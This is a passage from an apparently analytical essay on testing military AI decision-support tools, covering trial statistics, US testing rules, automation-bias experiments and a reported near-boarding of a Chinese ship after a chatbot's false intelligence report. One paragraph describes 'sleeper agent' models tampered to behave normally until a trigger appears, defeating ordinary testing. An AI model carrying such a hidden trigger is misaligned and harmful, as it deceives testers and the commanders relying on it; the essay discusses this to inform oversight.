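| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

One failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent. Whether these rates are acceptable depends partly on how much the military uses the tool. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. It gives no error rate, but at 1 per cent, about ten of those targets would have been faulty.

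The calculation is also valid only if the trials are representative. If 270 of the 300 took place over desert and 30 over snow, the upper limit on the failure rate for snow alone is 9.5 per cent. If the 300 pictures show only ten vehicles, the test is closer to ten trials than to 300, and ten successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26 per cent.

Deliberate tampering is even harder to detect. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn of "sleeper agents", models that someone has altered to behave normally until a particular trigger appears. However many trials such a model passed without the trigger, they would not show how it behaves when the trigger appears. The evidence for this danger comes from experiments on models, not from fielded military tools.

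### Updates and user-built workflows

A test result applies only to the version of the tool that was tested. Suppose an old version makes 50 errors in 1,000 trials and a new version makes 40 in the same trials, including 25 on cases the old version got right. The new version is better on average, but officers who had learned where the old one failed now have 25 unfamiliar errors to watch for.

Kane and Chaudhry argue that "test now, deploy forever" is obsolete. The Pentagon's older AI systems did one task and stayed fixed, while generative models do many tasks and change constantly. The department's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt frontier models, the most capable ones available, within 30 days of release. On 1 May the department raised the number of frontier-model suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If an officer needs half an hour to judge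 each trial, 300 trials take 150 hours for one model and 1,200 hours for eight.

Testers can save time by rerunning an old set of trials automatically, at least where the right answers are known. But a set of 300 trials is often too small to compare two versions of a tool. If the failure rate rose from 5 to 8 per cent, testers would expect 24 failures instead of 15, a difference that chance could easily produce. And if developers keep adjusting a model until it passes the same trials, the held-out data becomes close to training data.

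Users can make a test out of date by connecting tools in new ways, even if no model changes. Maven lets them build their own workflows, as US Transportation Command did during the Iran war. Suppose the developers tested the launcher-finder as an aid for analysts, who discard its mistakes, and a sergeant then connected it to a program that forecasts demand for ammunition. Each launcher it wrongly reported would raise the forecast, and nobody would have tested that combination. With ten components to choose from, users can build 720 different chains of three, so testers cannot check them all in advance. They could instead limit which outputs may feed which programs, or require a short test before other units adopt a workflow.

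MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 treats AI-generated code, including scripts, as unverified input that needs the same kind of review as code written by hand. Development teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software, which lets a tester connect a result to the right version. Reviewing code for programming mistakes cannot measure how often a working program recommends the wrong unit.

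### Which US rules apply to a tool that only recommends

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023 version), is the main US policy on autonomy in weapons. It covers autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must go through realistic testing against opponents who adapt. After the initial operational tests, the armed services must test whether further changes to a system have damaged its critical safety features, and watch for changes in its design or operating environment that call for new tests.

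The directive's section on testing sets no minimum number of trials and no pass mark. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* similarly criticizes it for lacking specific testing protocols for AI. The directive does require "rigorous" testing of AI components and makes a senior Pentagon official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that it does not cover tools that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action. Their conclusion seems clearly right for tools that plan ammunition or forecast adversary behaviour.

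Targeting tools are harder to classify. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapon systems that identify potential targets, point them out to an operator and prioritise the selected ones. Software that does this inside a missile launcher falls under the directive. Whether the same software is covered on a headquarters computer depends on whether the computer counts as part of a weapon system, a term defined in the department's dictionary and not in the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the government should change the definition so that software which fuses sensor data and selects targets counts as a weapon system in its own right.

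A decision-support tool can become part of an autonomous weapon system without any change to its algorithm. This would happen if a commander let a launcher-finding tool send its first choice straight to a battery that fired automatically. The combined system would need approval from three senior officials before fielding, unless it fell under an exception, such as the one for certain local defences against incoming attacks. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, already envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

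Tools outside the directive still come under the department's 2020 AI ethical principles. One of these requires AI to have explicit, well-defined uses and to be tested within those uses throughout its life. This principle is hard to apply to a chatbot that answers any question a staff officer types, or to a workflow the developers never imagined. The directive requires the department's chief AI officer to issue guidance on testing AI in weapon systems and on testable requirements for AI-enabled systems generally.

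A 2021 Pentagon memo added six tenets for responsible AI, which encourage verification and real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials about ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. Still, if nobody has planned to collect data from use, a team may be unable to measure the tool's error rate after fielding.

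British and NATO policies apply to AI whether or not it is part of a weapon. JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 policy on dependable AI, covers AI across defence, including tools that only make recommendations. NATO's 2021 AI strategy contains a reliability principle in nearly the same words as the American one. The principle is a commitment by the allies but sets no test procedure, so its effect depends on how each ally tests its own tools.

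### A smaller test office and a faster timetable

The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational testing of major programmes independently of the services that buy them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its reorganisation on 27 May 2025. His memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), described some of the office's functions as redundant and a hindrance to fielding the best systems quickly. *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (Military Times, 2025) reports that the order reduced the office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader.

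POGO calculates that the order removed more than half the staff. The order also ended the office's authority to hire the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* reported that one of these contractors, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a Pentagon-funded research organisation, received notice that all its work for the office was over.

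A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. This is testimony from staff whose office had shrunk, not a count of faulty weapons. Some staff also worried that the services could use a faster acquisition route to avoid certain tests.

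The office's formal duty covers programmes above certain cost thresholds and others that it or the defence secretary designates. That might include a large system but probably not an application that a command builds in two weeks, even if the office had all its former staff. The cuts therefore matter most for big programmes, while small tools depend on whatever testing their service or command does.

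Several changes in 2026 also favoured speed. The January strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements unless a law imposes them. On 5 June, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that called for faster adoption of AI. One of its four pillars was assurance, which Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises as ensuring that AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum did not name an office to do this or direct money to it.

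NSPM-11 also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. An updated directive could settle whether it covers targeting software. Congress has moved in the opposite direction to the waivers. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models.

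### Published error rates

The best-known percentages come from the DASH trials, which tested experimental tools. Accounts of tools in service, such as Probasco's account of Maven and the Army's account of Ask Chief, often give speed or the number of users instead. The VIEWS conflict forecasts are an exception because outsiders can score them.

Tests of general-purpose models are a poor substitute for testing the tool itself. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models gave invented answers to roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions. Newer models may do better or worse, and answering a factual question is a different task from ranking aircraft from a table of their fuel and weapons. The wide range suggests that a headquarters should not assume an error rate measured on another model or task applies to its own tool.

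Armed forces have good reason to keep some test results from the public. An enemy who knows that a classifier fails on vehicles under wet netting will use netting to hide its vehicles. But the forces can still share these results with the tool's users. A staff officer deciding how carefully to check a recommendation needs to know the tool's error rate, the version tested, the number of trials and the test conditions.

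### Field it now or set a standard first

According to KJZZ, Hegseth has argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Supporters of fast fielding can point out that delay also harms people, since staff without a shared database may go on treating a protected site as a target. Users in the field also find faults that laboratory testers would not think to test for, and developers can fix them within days.

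Suppose planners working by hand make 1,000 assignments a month, 100 of them faulty. If a new tool would make only 50 faulty assignments per 1,000, holding it back for six months results in 300 extra faults. If it would make 150, fielding it at once results in 300 extra faults over the same period. A test of 200 representative cases, which might take two weeks, would usually be enough to tell which is true, because testers would expect about 10 faults at the lower rate and 30 at the higher. A short test is therefore worth the delay. Proving that the tool makes no more than one fault in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a fault, so requiring that proof makes sense only where a single fault does great harm.

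User feedback works best when mistakes are obvious and do little harm, such as a wrong radio frequency in an air tasking order, which a pilot will soon report. A unit may never learn that the tool mistook a farm truck for a launcher, because the strike destroyed the evidence. If the tool misses a launcher, users will not report the error until the launcher fires.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose a department-wide acquisition framework that would require tools to resist enemy manipulation and reliably follow the intent of their commanders and operators before the Pentagon buys them. It could also require tools to produce a readable, faithful record of how they reached an answer, and suppliers to declare where nobody can interpret the model. They call for more money for testing before the congressional framework is ready, and for trials in realistic simulated "military ranges" that include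 time pressure and a risk of escalation.

The proposal covers the tools that Directive 3000.09 seems to leave out and would give buyers a reason to refuse a weak product. It sets no maximum error rate or number of trials, so two buyers could apply it very differently. The demand for faithful reasoning is also hard to test, because a language model can write a persuasive explanation for a plan that cannot work.

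Kane and Chaudhry want wider adoption and agree with the Pentagon that many of the old barriers had to be removed, but they object that rushed testing can slow adoption. If nobody has found out where a model fails, operators discover the failures during operations, stop trusting the tool and go back to working without it. That is plausible, although operators who never notice the failures may trust the tool too much instead.

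### Past performance or fit

In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) argues for judging a system by whether it fits its operational environment well enough to produce useful understanding and support sound judgment. He divides this fit into representational, inferential and adaptive fit. He argues that reliability, transparency and past performance are not sufficient standards for systems that work with probabilities and whose workings are often opaque.

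For the launcher-finder, representational fit would concern whether its data and categories match what is on the ground. A tool whose only labels are "tank", "truck" and "launcher" fits badly in a district full of farm machinery. Inferential fit would concern whether the tool's conclusions make sense there, for example whether a parked launcher suggests a coming attack. Adaptive fit would concern how well the tool performs when the enemy starts using decoys.

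Pfaff is right that a good record can mislead when conditions change. But a tool's use of probabilities is not in itself a reason to discard its past performance. Testers have long used repeated trials to measure weapons that hit only some of the time. The difficulty is deciding which past trials resemble the next battle, and Pfaff's three kinds of fit could help.

An officer's judgement that a tool suits a particular place, such as a snowy valley, also needs evidence, because the officer could be as wrong as the tool. The obvious way to check is to run the tool on pictures from that valley.

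## How operators come to follow a recommendation

Having a person review a tool's advice can make the final decisions less accurate. Suppose a tool classifies each of 1,000 vehicles as a missile launcher or not, and gets 900 right. Its operator follows 95 per cent of the right answers and 80 per cent of the wrong ones. Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one always corrects it. The operator therefore corrects 20 wrong answers but rejects 45 right ones, which lowers accuracy from 90 to 87.5 per cent.

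| | Operator follows | Operator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool is right | 855 (correct) | 45 (wrong) | 900 |
| Tool is wrong | 80 (wrong) | 20 (correct) | 100 |

Together, the operator and the tool are right in 87.5 per cent of the 1,000 cases, compared with 90 per cent for the tool alone, because the operator corrects 20 of the tool's mistakes but adds 45 new ones.

Review improves accuracy only if the operator can tell the tool's right answers from its wrong ones. This tool gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so the operator has to be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. This operator rejects 20 per cent of wrong answers and 5 per cent of right ones, a ratio of only four to one, so review lowers accuracy. The same rejection rates would improve accuracy if the tool gave fewer than four right answers for every wrong one.

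| Share of the tool's answers that are right | How many times likelier the operator must be to reject a wrong answer | Accuracy with this operator |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 72.5% |
| 80% | 4 | 80% |
| 90% | 9 | 87.5% |
| 99% | 99 | about 94% |

An operator who accepted every answer would do better than one who sometimes objected if the tool were 90 per cent accurate. But if snow cut its accuracy to 70 per cent, the operator who sometimes objected would become useful again, and the one who accepted everything would pass on 300 mistakes in every 1,000 answers.

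Overall accuracy also weights all mistakes equally. Suppose all 1,000 answers are "launcher" and aircraft attack whatever the operator confirms. The operator then spares 20 farm trucks and lets 45 launchers go. A commander who considers a strike on a truck more than 2.25 times as bad as a missed launcher should keep the operator, even though accuracy falls.

Review helps less when there are more than two options, because an officer who rightly rejects the weapon a tool recommends still has to pick a better one. If the officer picks a better one only half the time, the combined accuracy in the original example falls to 86.5 per cent.

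Researchers can measure how often people follow right and wrong advice only if they know which advice was wrong. In operations nobody may ever find out, so most of the evidence comes from experiments. Participants usually answer a question, see the advice, and then answer again.

### People who followed a random robot

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had participants act as drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each picture marking either enemies or civilians. They then saw one picture again without its symbol and had to remember whether the symbol had marked enemies or civilians.

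After a robot gave its own opinion, the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and the instructions included a reminder that mistakes could kill children. Participants didn't know that the robot's opinions were random. It disagreed with them half the time, whether they were right or wrong.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
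|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The last figure is worse than guessing. People's first answers were right about two-thirds of the time, so a robot that objected at random was usually objecting to a right answer. Participants had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, because they were more likely to change a wrong answer. They were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse.

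A robot's appearance made little difference. In the first experiment, a life-sized robot had no more influence than a projection of one. In the second, people changed their answers 67.9 per cent of the time with a talking humanoid and 65.1 per cent of the time with a machine that displayed its advice in a text box, which is closer to the software on a headquarters screen.

Many of the participants who reversed their answers to follow the robot had doubts. In the first experiment, their average confidence was 49 on a scale from 0 to 100 before they reversed, compared with 66 for those who kept their answers. Their average was still 48 after they followed the robot, which suggests that an operator can follow a tool without being convinced by it.

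Participants had some reason to follow the robot. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. On a yes-or-no question, someone who has no other way to tell good advice from bad does best to follow a more accurate adviser whenever they disagree. But the participants misjudged the robot's reliability, which they could not check because they never learned whether they or the robot had been right. An officer who never learns what a strike hit is likewise unable to check the reliability of the system that recommended it.

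Holbrook and colleagues made the task hard on purpose, and they write that it does not model how armed forces identify real targets. Their results show that people will follow bad advice from a machine. They do not show that people follow machines more readily than they follow other people, because no group in the study received random advice from a person.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries

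For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. The Chinese and Russian participants all lived in cities. Participants had to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, with advice from either an AI program or a human analyst.

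People's reliance on the AI depended on how much they knew about AI. Those with the least experience were slightly more inclined to reject the program's advice. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners who have learned a little overestimate how much they understand. People's decisions also depended on the difficulty of the task, their general trust in AI and how the adviser's competence was described.

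This curve implies that when armed forces introduce a tool quickly, a short demonstration might turn people who distrust the software into people who trust it too much. But the experiment compared different people at one time, so it cannot show that any one person's bias rises and falls as they learn.

The evidence is also limited for people with the most AI background. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants correctly answered both questions about how AI works. The measure of AI background also counted familiarity and everyday use, so most high scorers had probably used or read about AI a lot without being able to explain it.

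### What the West Point cadets did

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They call the results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

Officers might show more bias than the public because they have to decide quickly, know their own limits under pressure, and may lack the technical knowledge to see where a program will fail. But cadets might show less, because they take courses on military technology and decision-making and expect to use such programs when lives depend on them.

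The cadets took the survey in May 2025. All were enrolled in a compulsory course on international relations, so they were not just the students most interested in technology. The course director invited 529 cadets and offered a tiny amount of course credit, and 45 per cent completed the survey. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the nine-country study who had been to university and were no older than 25.

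The experiment had five steps.

1. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail.
2. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned after each one whether they had been right.
3. They judged ten more aircraft, five easier and five harder, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. The pictures hid some of the features.
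4. In most rounds they then saw advice from an AI program or a human analyst. A note said either that the adviser had extensive testing and training on such pictures or that this was still under way. The researchers varied at random whether the advice was right.
5. Participants saw their first answer again and could keep it or change it.

Kahn and colleagues measured bias using only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the picture against the guide. In the harder rounds, the picture hid one feature completely, so nobody could be sure the advice was wrong.

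| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer after wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Modelled chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The two groups' rejection rates were about the same, although the researchers had predicted a lower rate for the cadets.

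### Two denominators for one error

The table contains two rates for the same error because their denominators differ. The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent appear to be shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and the error was impossible. About half the advice was wrong, so the error rate when the advice was wrong was about 8 per cent for the cadets (20 errors in half of 516 trials) and about 18 per cent for the public (143 errors in half of 1,592).

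These figures are close to the modelled ones, which Kahn and colleagues estimated from 870 trials in which the AI was wrong. Their model also allowed for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and trust in it. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public. The modelled rates are the better guide for a headquarters that wants to know what share of wrong advice its staff will accept, because the lower pair would change if the tool made fewer mistakes, even if its users were no more careful.

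The totals behind the rejection figures seem to include trials in which the participant and the AI agreed from the start, although the paper describes a count of trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The 236 cadets each judged five easier aircraft and had AI advice 44 per cent of the time, which makes about 519 trials with advice, almost exactly the number in the table. The same calculation for the public also comes close. Because the researchers counted only a change of answer as following advice, someone who gave the right answer, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as rejecting right advice.

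Cadets may have been much more willing than the public to accept a correction, although the published rejection rates are nearly equal. This rough estimate assumes that half the advice was right and that people's first answers were as accurate as during practice, when cadets got 77 per cent right and the public 52. The cadets would then have started with a wrong answer in about 59 of the 258 trials with right advice, and they changed to the right answer in 29, or about half. The public would have started wrong in about 380 of 796 such trials and changed to the right answer in 78, or about one in five.

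Under the same assumptions, the gap is wider when the advice is wrong. When the AI contradicted a right answer, the cadets would have changed their answer about 10 per cent of the time and the public about 35 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because first answers in the timed rounds may have been less accurate than in practice. The actual rates could be calculated from the trial records.

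Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer, but they report that aversion was significantly more common than automation bias in both groups. That comparison is weak if many of the supposed rejections were cases of agreement.

### Did West Point make the difference?

The cadets followed wrong advice less often, which is fairly good evidence that the two groups behaved differently but much weaker evidence that military training was the reason.

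The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of AI and the average person's understanding of AI had probably not changed much. They also concede that more exposure to AI tools since 2022 explains some of the cadets' higher scores for AI background. Three more years of exposure to AI tools could have made civilians more careful too. Testing a civilian group in the same month as the cadets would have avoided this problem.

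The groups' practice scores differ greatly, and the public's 52 per cent is barely better than guessing on a question with two possible answers. A participant who cannot tell the aircraft apart has good reason to accept help that someone who can see that the tail is wrong would reasonably refuse. The difference between the groups remained clear after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores. But five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, so the adjustment may not have removed the whole effect of skill.

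The groups differed in other ways too. The members of the public came from nine countries, and the cadets came from an American academy. The cadets were also more likely to be men and to have studied science or engineering.

Twenty errors is also a small number, and several may have come from the same person. The simple comparison of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent assumes that every trial is independent, in which case a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1 time in 1,000. In the model, which accounts for repeated answers by the same person, the gap is still statistically significant, but only at the weaker threshold of 1 in 20.

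The experiment could not test errors of omission, such as overlooking a launcher that the software had not marked, because participants gave only one answer when they received no advice.

The advice was also wrong much more often than advice from a useful tool would be. If people check less when a tool is nearly always right, the cadets might follow a larger share of wrong advice from a good tool than they did here. Cadets are also younger and less experienced than the officers who run a headquarters. Kahn and colleagues call for similar tests on sergeants, members of other services and mid-career officers.

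### Trust in a label

The cadets changed their answers more often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when they were told its testing was unfinished (4.6 per cent). The description made almost no difference to the comparison group of young civilians. The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as these, so the difference between the two descriptions is more informative than the percentages themselves.

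Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying more on a well-tested tool is sensible, but the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the adviser described as "extensively tested" was no more accurate than the other. The cadets responded to the description, and they might respond in the same way to a claim about testing in a supplier's brochure.

Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. The cadets changed their answers 6.5 per cent of the time when the AI advised them and 6.1 per cent when the human analyst did. The young civilians changed theirs 12.1 and 11.1 per cent of the time, and neither difference was statistically significant. Some automation bias may therefore be an ordinary willingness to take advice. A staff that replaced a tool with an equally fallible analyst might follow the analyst's mistakes about as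 often as it had followed the tool's.

Results from attitude surveys differ slightly. The cadets were both more excited about AI than the civilians and more worried about its dangers. On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the civilians agreed. *AI, Trust, and the War Room* (2025), Paul Lushenko's study of the US military, used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge invented options that differ in several features at once. According to Kahn and colleagues, his work shows that military respondents trust AI in theory but are conservative about how it should be used and supervised. Cautious survey answers do not show how an officer will act with 40 seconds left to confirm a target.

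### Why a reliable tool gets less checking

People make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varies, according to a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that Kahn and colleagues cite. One reason may be that checking an accurate tool rarely uncovers a mistake. Suppose each check takes two minutes. If the tool is wrong one time in five, an analyst finds a mistake for every ten minutes of checking on average. If it is wrong one time in a hundred, finding a mistake takes more than three hours on average. The analyst also sees too few failures to learn to recognise them.

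Analysts can show more automation bias with one tool than with another and still make fewer mistakes. Suppose they miss 40 per cent of the errors of a tool that is 80 per cent accurate and 90 per cent of the errors of one that is 99 per cent accurate. In 1,000 cases, they would miss 80 errors with the first tool and 9 with the second, so a headquarters should still prefer the second.

Relying on the better tool becomes dangerous when conditions change. If a new camouflage pattern cuts its accuracy to 80 per cent and analysts still miss 90 per cent of its errors, 180 errors will go unnoticed. That is more than twice as many as with the weaker tool, because that tool's users kept checking its output.

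The kind of mistake also matters. Kahn and colleagues point out that current AI tends to produce plausible false outputs instead of obvious failures. The DASH-2 example of an infrared weapon chosen on a cloudy day is a mistake of this kind.

CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* describes people's misunderstanding of what a tool can do as a significant contributor to harmful incidents. It also compares Airbus and Boeing aircraft and concludes that interface design can contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

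### Workload and time pressure

An officer can over-rely on a tool simply because there is no time to check its recommendations. If a recommendation arrives every minute and each takes four minutes to check, the officer can check only 15 of the 60 that arrive in an hour. If the officer picks those 15 at random, they will miss three-quarters of the errors on average, even if every check is accurate.

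The officer could approve only the recommendations they have checked. But if 90 per cent of the recommendations are right, this would discard about 40 good ones every hour, and a commander who wants faster strikes is unlikely to accept that. Research in medicine and other fields also links automation bias to heavy workloads, complex tasks and short deadlines, all of which leave people with less attention for checking.

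In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had participants match Tomahawk missiles on several ships with planned strikes. There were too few missiles to cover every strike. Each missile needed the right navigation equipment and warhead for its strike. A good plan also covered the most important strikes, used the missiles most likely to hit, and preferred ships due back in port soon.

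Participants could match missiles by hand or press a button for an automatic plan. The automatic plan never broke the rules on equipment and warheads, but it usually wasn't the best one available. Each participant did the task twice, with five minutes each time. In one version, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the strikes' order of priority, leaving 90 seconds to plan again.

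Under this pressure, the odds of using the automatic planner more often were twice as high, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.16 to 3.42. The quality of the plans did not differ significantly. Boussemart and colleagues suggest that the pressure may have been too mild to affect performance, or that the extra use of automation may have offset its effect.

The data came from only 16 people, most of them students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The new orders also gave participants a second plan to make, so they had a reason to press the button besides the shortage of time. To separate the two effects, the researchers could have changed the priorities early in the task for one group and late for another.

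The experiment also measures use of the planner, not over-reliance on it. A participant who asked for a valid plan with a minute left was probably making good use of the tool. To measure automation bias, the researchers would have had to make the planner sometimes assign the wrong warhead and count how often participants failed to notice.

Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the automatic planner when the orders changed but had been under too much pressure to think of it. So time pressure can also make people stick with a slow method they already know.

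### Why people refuse good advice

Some participants in the missile experiment would not use the automatic planner. They disliked relying on an unfamiliar algorithm, especially one the instructions called suboptimal, and they thought they could do better by hand. Most of them also said that learning how it worked wasn't worth the effort. Boussemart and colleagues had the impression that these people suffered most when the orders changed, because each had been building a perfect plan for the old priorities.

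The participant with the best score under pressure trusted the algorithm and thought its plan was good enough. After the orders changed, he asked for a new plan and then altered the assignment of two missiles. He let the program do most of the matching and spent his remaining time on the part he could improve. One person's result proves little, but it shows that an operator can use a tool without blindly accepting its plan or rejecting it.

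An experienced US Air Force officer in the same experiment was used to designing flight plans with a computer and also accepted the automatic plan as good enough. This habit was suitable because the software's plans always followed the equipment rules, but it would have been dangerous if some plans had broken them.

Rejecting a tool's advice can be reasonable even when the advice is right. Someone who knows the aircraft well and sees the tail clearly should not change their answer because an untested program disagrees. Researchers can call the rejection aversion only if the person had evidence that the program was more reliable than their own judgment. In the West Point experiment, participants never learned how accurate the AI was.

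Algorithm aversion gets less attention than automation bias in debates about military AI, perhaps partly because people tend to blame harmful actions more than harmful failures to act. But rejecting correct advice can also lead to deaths. Kahn and colleagues cite the crew of the USS Vincennes, who rejected a correct identification by their ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

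### More trust, less trust and better judgment

The same operator can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion. An operator may follow 80 per cent of a tool's wrong answers and still reject some of its right ones, as in the first example. A general warning to trust the tool less would probably make that operator reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. The table compares four invented operators, each working with a tool that is right 90 per cent of the time.

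| Operator | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 99% | 95% | 89.6% |
| The operator in the first example | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |
| Sceptical | 80% | 40% | 78.0% |
| Discerning | 98% | 50% | 93.2% |

The sceptical operator catches the most mistakes by the tool but has the lowest accuracy. Only the discerning operator is more accurate than the tool alone, because they follow nearly all of its correct advice and half of its wrong advice. The sceptical operator would therefore rank first in a study that reports only how often people follow wrong advice.

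To tell good advice from bad, people need some information that the tool lacks or has misread. In the aircraft experiment, participants had a guide they could compare with the picture. Holbrook and colleagues' participants had only their memory of a briefly shown image, and they reversed their answers in most disagreements with the tool. Even by the rough estimate above, the public in the aircraft experiment gave way to wrong advice much less often. The two tasks differ in many ways, but the contrast fits the idea that people follow a tool more when they can't check it.

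Many staff decisions are hard to check in the time available. A targeting officer may be able to look at a picture again, but a planner can't quickly verify a schedule for 200 aircraft or a forecast of what an enemy brigade will do next week. Performance on such work may therefore be worse than the aircraft results suggest.

People in these identification experiments also committed to an answer before they saw any advice. In Maven, the yellow box is already on the picture when the analyst first sees it. An analyst with no earlier answer to defend may follow the software more readily than the cadets did. The published switching rates cannot measure this, because they record how often people changed an answer they had already given.

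## How a wrong output travels through a headquarters

In the experiments on automation bias, one person weighs one piece of advice, but in a headquarters, whoever accepts a tool's output usually passes it on to people who never saw the tool. A mistake can get through several offices this way even if everyone in them works conscientiously.

One reason is that staff put many kinds of information into documents that look alike. Suppose a commander receives 100 intelligence reports a month. Ninety come from ordinary analysis and are right 98 per cent of the time. The other ten repeat what a chatbot concluded from some documents, and are right 80 per cent of the time. If all 100 have the same layout, the commander can learn only that the reports are right about 96 per cent of the time, and can't tell which ten have a one in five chance of being wrong.

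### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, US forces received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. They came close to boarding the ship before officials found that the report was wrong. Two CNN reporters, Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed the incident that September. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises the account that their four anonymous sources gave:

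1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the material on board.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.
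4. Commanders prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board, and military aircraft took off.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, learned how the analyst had produced it and called the operation off.

No official has publicly confirmed this account. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Pentagon and the Pacific headquarters did not answer CNN's questions, and that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, did not immediately reply to a request for comment. Three senior Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate, but they relied on the press report and wrote only of a "potential AI-hallucination" (Gulf News, *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*).

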